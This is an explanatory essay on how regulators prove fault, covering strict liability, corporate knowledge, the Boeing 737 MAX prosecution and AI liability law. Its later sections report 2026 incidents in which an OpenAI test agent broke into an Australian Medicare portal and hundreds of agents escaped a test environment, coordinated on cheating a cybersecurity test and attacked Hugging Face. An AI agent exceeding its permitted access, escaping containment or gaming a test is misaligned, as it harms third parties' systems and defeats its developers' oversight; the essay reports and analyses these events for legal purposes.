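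Competitors have more money and a stronger motive. A Google executive blamed the DMA's effects on "a small group of self-serving complainants". This is probably partly true, but a self-serving complaint can still be correct. A developer that delayed its own model by two weeks to run a safety test has good reason to report a rival that skipped it, though it may hesitate if it has skipped tests itself. Developers could also use a right to sue to harass each other. Letting rivals complain, and requiring the regulator to give a reasoned answer by a deadline, would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

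None of these reforms helps a regulator that can't pay the costs of losing a case. The Trade Practices Commission had the right policy but still gave up its appeal against the transport companies because of the cost. After the royal commission, the Australian government gave ASIC an extra A$404 million over four years. An AI regulator would need a similar reserve for legal costs, preferably one that the government could not cut during a case.

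## Whether the regulator should have to prove intent or knowledge

A regulator with little money for lawyers has good reason to avoid cases that depend on proving what someone knew or intended. Many safety laws help by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Yet the officials who enforce these laws often prosecute only when they think someone was to blame.

### Officials look for blame even when the law does not

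In 1972 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the conviction of the paper manufacturer Alphacell for polluting a river. Debris had blocked the company's pumps, and dirty water overflowed from its settling tanks. The judges held that Alphacell was guilty even if it had not been negligent. They described such offences as "not criminal in any real sense".

Inspectors at the time rarely treated such breaches as crimes either. The sociologist W. G. Carson, who published his findings in 1970, studied several years of work by the British Factory Inspectorate. The Law Commission's *Strict Liability and the Enforcement of the Factories Act 1961*, which lawyers at the University of Kent completed in 1969, reports that inspectors had formally recorded 3,800 breaches on 687 occasions and started criminal proceedings on ten of those occasions. Inspectors had to choose which cases to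 prosecute, and the statute gave them little guidance.

Hawkins found that British pollution officers chose largely by blame. They tended to reserve prosecution for companies that had polluted deliberately or carelessly, or had ignored repeated requests to stop, although the law required no proof of any of this. Grabosky and Braithwaite found something similar in Australia. Senior officials named these factors as making a prosecution more likely:

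| Factor | Share of agencies |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the offence or harm to the victim | 51% |
| Failure to fix the problem after a warning | 46% |
| Repeat offending | 42% |
| Intent | 32% |
| Public pressure to prosecute | 20% |

The figure for intent probably understates how much blame matters. Some officials who named failure to fix a problem after a warning may have been thinking about what the company knew, since a company that has been warned usually knows about the problem. Others may have cared only that the hazard was still there.

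Half of the agencies that prosecuted won more than 90% of their cases. Strict liability would help explain this, since a company has little left to argue once the regulator has proved the breach. But regulators who prosecute only the most blameworthy companies would also win most of the time.

Strict liability also depends on fault more than its name suggests. The Law Commission pointed out that the Factories Act required employers to fence every "dangerous" part of a machine, but a part was dangerous only if someone could reasonably foresee that it would injure a worker, so an employer who left one unfenced had usually been careless. Employers had to meet other duties only "where reasonably practicable".

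Fault affects the outcome whether or not the law requires the regulator to prove it. If the law requires proof, the regulator has to present it to a court, and the company can contest the evidence. Under strict liability, an official decides privately whether the company was to blame, and nobody tests that decision. A company that the official wrongly thinks dishonest can be taken to court for a breach that got another company only a warning.

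### How much fault different laws require

Few laws choose simply between strict liability and intent. Some require different levels of fault for different breaches, and others make the company prove that it took care:

| Law | What the regulator must prove about fault |
|---|---|
| US securities law, schemes to defraud | Intent to deceive |
| US securities law, obtaining money through false statements | Negligence |
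| US workplace safety law, serious violations | The employer knew of the hazard or could have found it with reasonable care |
| US workplace safety law, wilful violations | Deliberate disregard of the law, or plain indifference to safety |
| UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, general duties | Nothing, but the company can defend itself by proving that it did what was reasonably practicable |
| EU data-protection fines | Intent or negligence |

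In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court decided which securities fraud rules require the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, to prove intent. Peter Aaron supervised salesmen at a stockbroking firm. Two of them falsely told investors that a lawn-care company was about to manufacture a small car. The lawn-care company's lawyer complained to Aaron, who did little to stop the salesmen. The SEC sought a court order against him and argued that it only had to prove negligence.

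The Court based its answer on the wording of each provision. One bans any "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", and the Court thought that nobody could devise a scheme without intending it. Another bans obtaining money through an untrue statement and doesn't mention a scheme, so the SEC only has to prove negligence. When the SEC suspects fraud but can't prove it, it can often bring a negligence case instead. Companies also find it much less embarrassing to settle a negligence charge than to admit to fraud.

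Under US workplace safety law, the size of the penalty depends partly on fault. The maximum civil penalty for a wilful violation is ten times the maximum for a serious one. The higher maximum also applies to repeated violations, for which the regulator, OSHA, does not have to prove wilfulness and can prove the earlier breaches from its own files. An employer that breaks a safety standard commits a crime only if the violation was wilful and killed a worker.

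Under British law, if a forklift truck hits a worker in a warehouse, HSE has to show that the company exposed its workers to a risk. The company then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, for example because a separate walkway would have cost far more than the small reduction in risk justified. Williams (2013), a barrister's essay on the 1974 Act, describes the result as "something close to strict liability". This puts most of the cost of protecting workers on employers, who are best able to assess the risk and insure against it.

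An outsider can't easily show that a developer had no good reason to leave out a test. Making the company prove that it took care solves this problem because the company has the records, and if it had a good reason, it can produce the email that explains it.

The EU reached a different compromise over data protection. In 2019 Berlin's data-protection authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data in an archive that could not delete it. A German court stopped the case because the authority had not identified a manager who was at fault. According to the German law firm Heuking (2023), the country's general law on fining companies required proof that an identified manager had acted intentionally or negligently.

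The EU's highest court rejected both that requirement and strict liability in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). It held that an authority can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The EU AI Act sets the same condition for fines on model providers.

The condition is not hard to meet. According to IEU Monitoring, a company meets it if it "could not have been unaware of the infringing nature of its conduct", whether or not it realised that it was breaking the rules. The managers need not have known about the breach, and the authority does not have to name the person who committed it. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) notes that the court took this low threshold from EU competition law. A large company with a legal department can rarely claim that it could not have known the rules.

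### Whose knowledge belongs to the company

Rules of attribution determine whose knowledge counts as the company's. English law long counted only the knowledge of the company's "directing mind and will", usually the directors and a few people to whom they had given full control of part of the business.

This made large companies very hard to convict. In a 1971 case, a Tesco supermarket had displayed a poster for cheap washing powder after the cheap packets ran out, and the manager had failed to check. The House of Lords decided that the manager was too junior to count as Tesco, so Tesco could blame him and escape conviction. English judges went further in a 2018 case about how Barclays raised money during the financial crisis. They decided that even the chief executive and finance director did not count as the bank for that deal, because the board had kept the power to make the final decision.

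But in a company with one owner and six employees, the owner's knowledge is obviously the company's. The old rule therefore made it easiest to convict the companies that could do the least damage.

Parliament changed the rule for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since December 2023, a company has been criminally liable for any of these crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within the authority of the job. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so the head of a large division could count. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the rule to every criminal offence.

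American federal law has long gone much further. A company is generally liable for a crime by any employee, however junior, who was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an American legal group that supports business, describes this rule as the usual basis for the agreements that prosecutors reach with companies. The rule makes liability so broad that most of the argument is about whether prosecutors should use it.

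Even the American rule normally requires one employee with a guilty mind, and in a large organisation the relevant knowledge may be spread among several innocent people. In 1987 a US appeals court faced this problem in a case against the Bank of New England, which had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The court accepted that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other American courts have been more doubtful, especially where the offence requires an intent to deceive, because combining what several honest employees knew does not show that any of them meant to deceive.

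Suppose a frontier developer is about to release a model. An engineer knows that the test for biological weapons risks never ran. A lawyer knows that the company's safety framework requires the test. The manager who approves the release believes that the test is complete. Each rule then gives a different answer:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Directing mind | The company does not know, because nobody at the top does |
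| Senior manager | The company does not know, because the manager was mistaken |
| US liability for employees | The company probably does not know, because no one employee knows enough |
| Pooled knowledge | The company knows, because the engineer and the lawyer together know everything relevant |
| *Deutsche Wohnen* | It doesn't matter who knew, and the company was probably negligent |

Pooled knowledge gets the more sensible result here, since a company should not benefit from its staff's failure to talk to each other. But the company's failing was that it had no way to get the engineer's information to the manager, which is better described as negligence than knowledge. A law that penalised negligence would reach the same result without attributing to the company knowledge that no one person had.

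Failure-to-prevent offences take roughly that approach. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A similar offence for fraud, which Parliament added in the 2023 Act, has applied to large organisations since September 2025. The prosecutor still has to prove that someone committed the bribery or fraud with the necessary intent, but not that anyone in the company's management knew about it.

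These offences would not cover the release in the example, because none of the three employees committed a crime. To cover it, Parliament would have to create a different offence, such as failing to prevent the release of an untested model.

Under Australia's criminal code, a prosecutor can also prove that a company intended a breach, knew of it or was reckless about it by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the breach. This is useful when everyone at a company knows that launch dates matter more than tests but nobody has put it in writing. Prosecutors have rarely used the provision, probably because it is harder to prove what a company's culture was than to prove what someone wrote in an email.

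### How a warning creates proof

A written warning makes knowledge much easier to prove, because a company that then repeats the breach can hardly claim it didn't know the rule applied.

The FTC has a statutory version of this, which is an exception to the general rule that it cannot seek a civil penalty for a company's first breach. It works roughly as follows:

1. The FTC wins a contested case against one company and issues a final order stating that a practice is unfair or deceptive. A settlement does not count.
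2. It sends the order to other companies, with a "notice of penalty offences" that explains which practices are unlawful.
3. If one of those companies then engages in the practice, the FTC can ask a court for a civil penalty for each violation. It has to prove that the company actually knew the practice was unlawful, and the notice is its main evidence.

In October 2021 the FTC sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies, many of them well known. It said that receiving a notice did not mean a company had done anything wrong. The notices cost the agency little to send, but they made it much riskier for the companies to break the law.

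For this method, the FTC needs an old order that closely matches the new practice, and it has no long history of contested cases about AI safety. A company could argue that it could not have learned how to describe its AI safety tests from an order about fake restaurant reviews. The first contested case against a frontier developer could be valuable mainly because the FTC could send the resulting order to all the other frontier developers.

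Ordinary warnings can serve the same purpose without a special statute. Berlin's authority objected to Deutsche Wohnen's archive in 2017, two years before it fined the company. The lawn-care company's lawyer had told Aaron that his salesmen were lying. And when OSHA tries to prove that a violation was wilful, an earlier citation for the same hazard is among its best evidence.

A warning doesn't prove that a later violation was deliberate. Suppose a developer forgets a test, the regulator writes to it, and three months later it releases another model without running the test. The letter proves that the company knew the test was required, but not that anyone knew it had been missed the second time, since the team might have forgotten again. A second lapse so soon after the warning would almost certainly be negligent, and it might be reckless if managers had not changed the release checklist.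 To prove that someone skipped the test deliberately, the regulator would still need a message or a witness.

It can also be hard to prove that the company itself knew. Under a directing-mind rule, a warning to a junior compliance officer might not count as telling the company, so the regulator should address it to the board and ask a named director to confirm receipt. The letter should identify the rule, the facts and what the company has to change, because a vague reminder to "take safety seriously" would not show that the company knew it was breaking the rule.

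A regulator that starts with persuasion has to decide how much to put in writing. A phone call encourages a frank answer but leaves no evidence if the company ignores it. A formal letter does, but the company will probably answer it through a lawyer. The regulator can talk first and then send a short note of what both sides agreed. It also has to follow up, because a company that hears nothing for two years after a warning can reasonably claim it thought the matter was closed.

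### Boeing and the two technical pilots

The criminal case over Boeing's 737 MAX depended on intent, and it took more than five years to end without a conviction.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first designed the software to work only at high speed, then extended it to the lower speeds flown shortly after take-off. The FAA group deciding how much training pilots would need relied on Boeing to tell it about such changes. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the software (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

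In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge was for deceiving the regulator, not for building an unsafe aircraft. According to the agreement prosecutors signed with Boeing the same day (US Department of Justice (2021)), two of the company's technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the aircraft's software. Because American law attributes employees' crimes to their employer, the pilots' intent was enough to make Boeing guilty.

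Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it later if the company keeps its promises. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement* breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, which was less than a tenth of the total.

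Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he had messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he went on to mislead the FAA to spare Boeing more expensive pilot training. Forkner's lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the critical changes and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, as AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reported.

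In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner, the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. One juror thought the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to FLYING.

The verdict made the case against Boeing look odd, because the company had admitted to a fraud committed through two pilots and a jury had acquitted the more senior of them, Forkner. If his defence was true, the engineers knew how the software worked and he knew what the FAA believed, but nobody compared the two. Under the doctrine of pooled knowledge, a court might then find that Boeing knew the FAA was wrong, but that would not show that Boeing meant to deceive it.

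In January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone intended this breach, or even convince a judge that it had happened, because Boeing had agreed in 2021 to leave that decision to them. Under the settlement, they only had to judge whether the company's procedures were adequate, which was much easier than proving what two pilots had intended.

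The prosecutors made little use of this advantage. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, invest $455 million in safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor (AviationPros' *Boeing Execs Prioritized Production Over Quality, DOJ Says*). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

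In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge against Boeing. Under the non-prosecution agreement, the company would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and hire a compliance consultant of its choosing. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

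Judge O'Connor of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas called this argument "unserious" in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025). The government had a confession to every element of the offence, signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. Forkner's acquittal did not trouble him, because Forkner had blamed Boeing's corporate culture and the government was now blaming it too.

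He was surely right that the confession would have been hard for Boeing to overcome. His point about culture is less convincing, because federal law has no equivalent of the Australian rule. Without the confession, prosecutors would still have needed an employee who meant to deceive the FAA. But O'Connor could not refuse the dismissal just because he thought it was a bad decision, and he granted it in November 2025.

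Some of the families appealed. The Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026, holding that prosecutors had consulted them properly and that the court had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. It refused to rehear the case in May, and its judgment took effect on 18 June. The US Department of Justice's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, listed no further appeal when the department updated it in July.

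The need to prove intent was only one reason the case ended this way. Prosecutors also chose to settle three times, the last two when they already had the confession. But the need to prove intent shaped the case from the beginning, because it led investigators to focus on two employees with embarrassing messages rather than on the people who had designed the software and planned the training. A rule that penalised a manufacturer for giving the FAA wrong information, whatever its staff knew, would have been much easier to enforce. It would probably also have brought in far less money, because the threat of a fraud conviction gave Boeing a strong reason to pay.

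### Reasons to require fault

The oldest argument for requiring proof of fault is that punishing someone who did nothing wrong is unfair. Government of Canada (1974), a law reform study, describes regulatory offences as favouring efficient administration, with "justice at a discount". The Law Commission's working party thought that, except in special cases, a criminal conviction should require at least negligence.

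The argument that it is unjust to punish without fault is weaker for companies than for people. A company can't go to prison or feel disgraced, and a civil penalty is not a criminal conviction. The company's shareholders lose money, but they also lose money when a careful company has bad luck. The argument is still persuasive if the penalty is very large. Most people would think it unjust to fine even a company €600 million for an accident that no reasonable developer could have prevented.

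Strict liability may also reduce respect for the law. If officials can prosecute honest mistakes, managers may see a conviction as bad luck, and convictions will do less harm to a company's reputation. The Kent researchers reported this as a common criticism, and it could be a problem for AI regulators, since publicity may be one of their better sanctions. Customers learn much more from a finding that a developer was negligent than from one that it broke a rule.

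Having to prove fault also makes a regulator ask why a breach happened. An inspector who only has to prove that a fire exit was padlocked might never learn that the night guard locked it because the alarm was broken. But regulators can investigate causes without having to prove them in court, and the mine managers in New South Wales were more willing to discuss causes when they did not expect a prosecution.

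No-fault penalties could also make developers too cautious. A developer that could owe a huge fine despite taking every reasonable precaution might hold back a useful model, or spend money on lawyers and insurance. This is a good reason to keep no-fault penalties moderate, but not a strong reason to abolish them, because a careful company will have fewer breaches and so will pay less often.

### Reasons not to require it

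Proving intent can take a long time. A regulator may be able to show within a week that no test took place, then spend two years looking for the message that explains why. A rule that requires knowledge also rewards managers who avoid finding things out. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the prosecutor has to show that the manager believed a problem was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so a manager who simply never asks usually isn't liable.

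Negligence is easier to prove, but the standard of care depends partly on what other frontier developers do. Suppose an outside review would cost a developer €2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a breach that causes €100 million of harm from 5% to 2%. If no other developer pays for such a review, a court might well decide that a reasonable company would not have done so either. Under a negligence rule, the developer would then pay nothing for the breach, so it would have no financial reason to buy the review.

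Under strict liability, with a fine equal to the harm and certain detection, the review would reduce the developer's expected fines from €5 million to €2 million a year. That €3 million saving is more than the review costs, so the developer would buy it without waiting for a court to decide that reviews were reasonable. The incentive disappears if fines are much smaller than the harm or the regulator rarely detects breaches.

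Investigators who search for intent also tend to find scapegoats, because they look for someone who wrote something incriminating, and senior people write less down. Forkner's message was about one conversation with the FAA, while the decisions about the software's design and the training programme involved many people over several years. If the regulator has to prove fault by the company as a whole, as in EU data protection law, it doesn't need to find an individual to blame.

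The main problem with dropping the fault requirement is that officials will probably look for blame anyway, so the decision about fault mostly moves from the courts to the regulator. This may be acceptable if the regulator publishes the factors it uses and gives written reasons, as a court would. It is much harder to accept if a company can't find out why the regulator singled it out.

In a 1978 pollution case against the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Canada's Supreme Court reached a sensible compromise on proof of fault. For most regulatory offences, the prosecutor has to prove only the breach, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable care. A regulator could use the same approach for moderate civil penalties on AI developers. An order to fix a problem should not require fault, larger penalties should require negligence or knowledge, and prosecution should require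 proof that someone acted deliberately or recklessly.

The defence would also give developers a reason to keep good records. A developer could use its release checklist, test logs and messages about the launch to show that it had taken care, but would have to pay the penalty if it had kept none of them.

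## Whose knowledge counts when an AI system causes the breach

Every rule for deciding what a company knew starts with what someone in the company knew or did. But an AI agent can break into a computer system without any employee intending it or even noticing. Prosecutors may then have nobody to charge, whereas if an employee had broken in on purpose, they could have charged her and, in the United States, probably her employer too.

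### What OpenAI knew about two break-ins

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending during an internal test of its models' abilities. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

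OpenAI discovered the break-in when it searched its records of past tests and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack in July. The Australian government found out later still:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
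| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the portal had a weakness |
| 24 September | The government announced the breach |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the gap between the break-in and the email at 84 days. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for roughly the first eight weeks, so it can only be criticized for that period for not watching its agents closely enough. For about the last month, its security team knew about it but the government still did not.

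It is less clear what the company's leaders knew during that month. The deputy prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. If Altman hadn't heard about the breach, then under the old English rule the company probably didn't know about it either, even though its security team had recorded it.

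In the Hugging Face attack, several hundred agents escaped from a test environment. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to an independent review cited in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only afterwards, from Hugging Face.

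California disputes how innocent that ignorance was. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. If an engineer saw an alert and dismissed it, someone at OpenAI knew of the problem or was reckless about it, but if nobody read the alert, the company was probably negligent. California may not yet know which happened, since it says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general.

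### Lawsuits over the break-ins

By early December 2026, public reporting showed no criminal charges against OpenAI over either incident. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, HeadTopics reported that OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences.

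The civil cases are all American. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in late September and asked a court to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. The non-profit does not claim that OpenAI's agents hacked it, and Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Florida's attorney general has asked for a broader order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved (National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

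California's suit uses two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the conduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for each customer who read a misleading safety promise.

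California does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Under the unfair competition law, a business practice can be unfair or misleading whatever the company intended. The nuisance claim may depend more on knowledge. In a case about lead paint, a California appeal court upheld the manufacturers' liability because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. This may be why California stresses that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous".

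OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That could be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but the argument is risky for the industry because the next developer whose agents escape will find it hard to call the problem unforeseeable.

### Why hacking laws fit these cases badly

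The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. An AI agent can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need a person who intended the access. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test and may well have intended to remove the model's safeguards for it, but no public evidence shows that any of them wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face.

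In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. An American appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, even though he had not meant to cause damage. OpenAI's researchers relied on a barrier that was supposed to keep their agents away from outside computers. If they knew the barrier was weak, they may have been reckless, but the statute Morris was convicted under requires the access to be intentional.

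LASST has a similar difficulty. It relies on California's anti-hacking law, whose main offences apply to someone who "knowingly accesses" a computer and takes or uses data without permission. In a civil case LASST needs less proof than a prosecutor would, but it has to prove the same things. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that restrict harmful cyber activity and then supervised the agents poorly, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Those facts would be good evidence of carelessness but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access while it was happening.

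The answer would change if an employee had watched the agents reach Hugging Face and let them continue, or had told them to attack it. Hacking laws apply as usual when a person uses an agent as a tool.

Australia's criminal code is at least as demanding. Its offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors could try to use the code's rule on corporate culture, but they would have to show that OpenAI's culture encouraged or tolerated break-ins, and a culture of rushing would probably not be enough.

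The Australian government is considering a new "failure to prevent" offence. A developer would be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

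Unlike Britain's offences of failing to prevent bribery or fraud, the proposed offence could apply even if no human had a guilty mind. But "harmful conduct" could cover anything from hacking a hospital to giving bad tax advice, so Parliament would need to define the term narrowly before making it the basis for a criminal conviction. So far the government has only agreed to consider options, and it plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

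### The fault wording in AI laws

AI laws differ greatly in how much fault they require, and the wording often varies between breaches of the same law:

| Law | Breach | Wording on fault |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Any breach by a model provider that can lead to a fine | "intentionally or negligently" |
| California SB 53 | Not following the company's own safety framework | None |
| California SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework | None, but with an exception for statements made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances" |
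| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | A false or materially misleading statement in a required document | "knowingly" |
| Texas TRAIGA | Developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" |

The European wording suits an AI agent's actions fairly well. The Deutsche Wohnen case showed that, in data protection, a regulator can prove a company was negligent without identifying a manager at fault. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI broke a duty in the Act. That may be harder than showing negligence, because at least one model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the Act's duties mainly concern models on the market.

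California's exception for honest statements covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a developer publishes a document saying that it ran every test in its framework, and everyone who worked on the document believed it. The statement was made in good faith, but if nobody had checked the test logs, a court could decide that it was not reasonable. This is close to a negligence standard, except that the company seems to have to show that its statement qualifies.

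The original wording of New York's RAISE Act would have let the same developer escape liability, because nobody knew the statement was false. The legislature has since amended the act to follow California's law closely, and the amended version appears to replace "knowingly" with the good-faith exception. If so, companies now have more reason to check what they publish.

The Texas law would probably not cover either break-in. Nothing suggests that OpenAI designed its agents to encourage crime, and the statute does not describe an agent that commits a crime while looking for statistics. The intent requirement works better against a company that sells a chatbot for writing blackmail letters.

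### Judging AI by what a careful company would do

The most developed proposal is in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by the law professors Ian Ayres, who helped devise the enforcement pyramid, and Jack Balkin. They argue that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so if liability depends on intention, a company could avoid it by having a program do the work. They want the law to hold AI to objective standards, which in practice means holding the people and companies who build and use it to those standards.

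Courts can already assign liability without proof of what someone actually intended. They can presume that he intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what he did, or they can ignore intention and ask whether he took reasonable care. In some areas they use strict liability. Ayres and Balkin apply the reasonable-care test to a chatbot that invents a damaging story about a politician. Under American libel law, a court would normally ask whether the publisher knew the story was false or was reckless about it. A chatbot knows nothing in that sense, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company designed it with reasonable precautions against such stories.

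They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce the care a company owes. If OpenAI had sent a junior researcher to collect Australian health statistics and he had broken into the portal to get them, the victim could probably have sued OpenAI as his employer. On this principle, using an AI agent instead shouldn't put OpenAI in a better position.

A court could treat an AI agent's goal as the company's intent, as American law does with an employee's intent, but this would make OpenAI guilty of intentional hacking however careful it had been. That would in effect be strict liability, with the stigma of a deliberate crime. The argument for doing so is that advanced agents have something like intentions. The Medicare agent tried one source, failed and then got round the controls on another, which looks a good deal like pursuing a goal. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025)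 similarly argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law could give AI agents duties of their own. Ayres and Balkin's approach also spares judges from deciding whether a program has a mind.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what a careful developer would have foreseen. California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the world, the Los Angeles Times reported, which suggests that it was new. Hugging Face's chief executive, who had no reason to help OpenAI's defence, also described it as "very weird and unprecedented".

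California probably has the better argument, because courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not every detail. Developers test a model in an isolated environment because it might otherwise reach something outside, even if hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack may have been a surprise. According to the state's complaint, the company had also warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost a decade.

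Some scholars think reasonable care is too weak a standard for developers. Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), partly because courts in negligence cases tend to consider whether a company left out a particular precaution and are less likely to consider whether it should have run a dangerous experiment at all. In the Hugging Face case, a court might spend months on the quality of the test environment's barriers, even though the more important decision was to switch off the model's safeguards and let hundreds of agents run at once.

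That decision is hard to judge, because regulators want developers to run such tests. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out if someone removes the refusals, so testers often remove the refusals first. The standard of care should therefore concern how well the developer contained and monitored the agents, not whether they were dangerous.

Objective standards are also a poor basis for severe punishment, so Ayres and Balkin's approach works best for fines, compensation and orders to fix a problem. Prosecutors can still apply the ordinary intent requirement to someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to break the law.

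### How to prove what a developer knew

Even under an objective standard, a regulator benefits from proving knowledge, because what is reasonable depends on what the company already knew. Frontier developers write down a lot about their models, so there is often more evidence than in the Boeing case. The most useful sources are probably these:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
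|---|---|---|
| A system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model | The company knew what the model could do | Whether it knew that its test environment was weak |
| Internal test results | Someone knew of a particular weakness | Whether the person who approved the next step had read them |
| A warning from staff | A named person knew of the risk on a certain date | Whether the warning was specific enough to act on |
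| An earlier incident | The company knew that its controls could fail | Whether the two failures had the same cause |

Regulators can easily get a system card, and the company will find it hard to dispute. A company that states in its system card that the model can find and exploit weaknesses in networks cannot later claim that it thought the model was harmless. But knowing about a general danger doesn't show that the company knew about a breach, just as knowing that a chainsaw can cut off a hand doesn't show that its owner knew the guard was loose.

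Staff warnings have the same problem. California quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. A court would learn more from one message from an engineer telling her manager that agents could get out of a particular test environment. California's SB 53 may help such messages reach directors. It requires large developers to have an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns and to report those concerns to their directors at least every quarter, which would make it hard for directors to claim they hadn't been told.

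Earlier incidents are the strongest evidence of what a company knew, if it learned of them before the breach in question. The Medicare break-in happened the month before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI apparently didn't find it until August, so it doesn't show what the company knew in July. It does suggest that OpenAI wasn't watching its agents closely enough.

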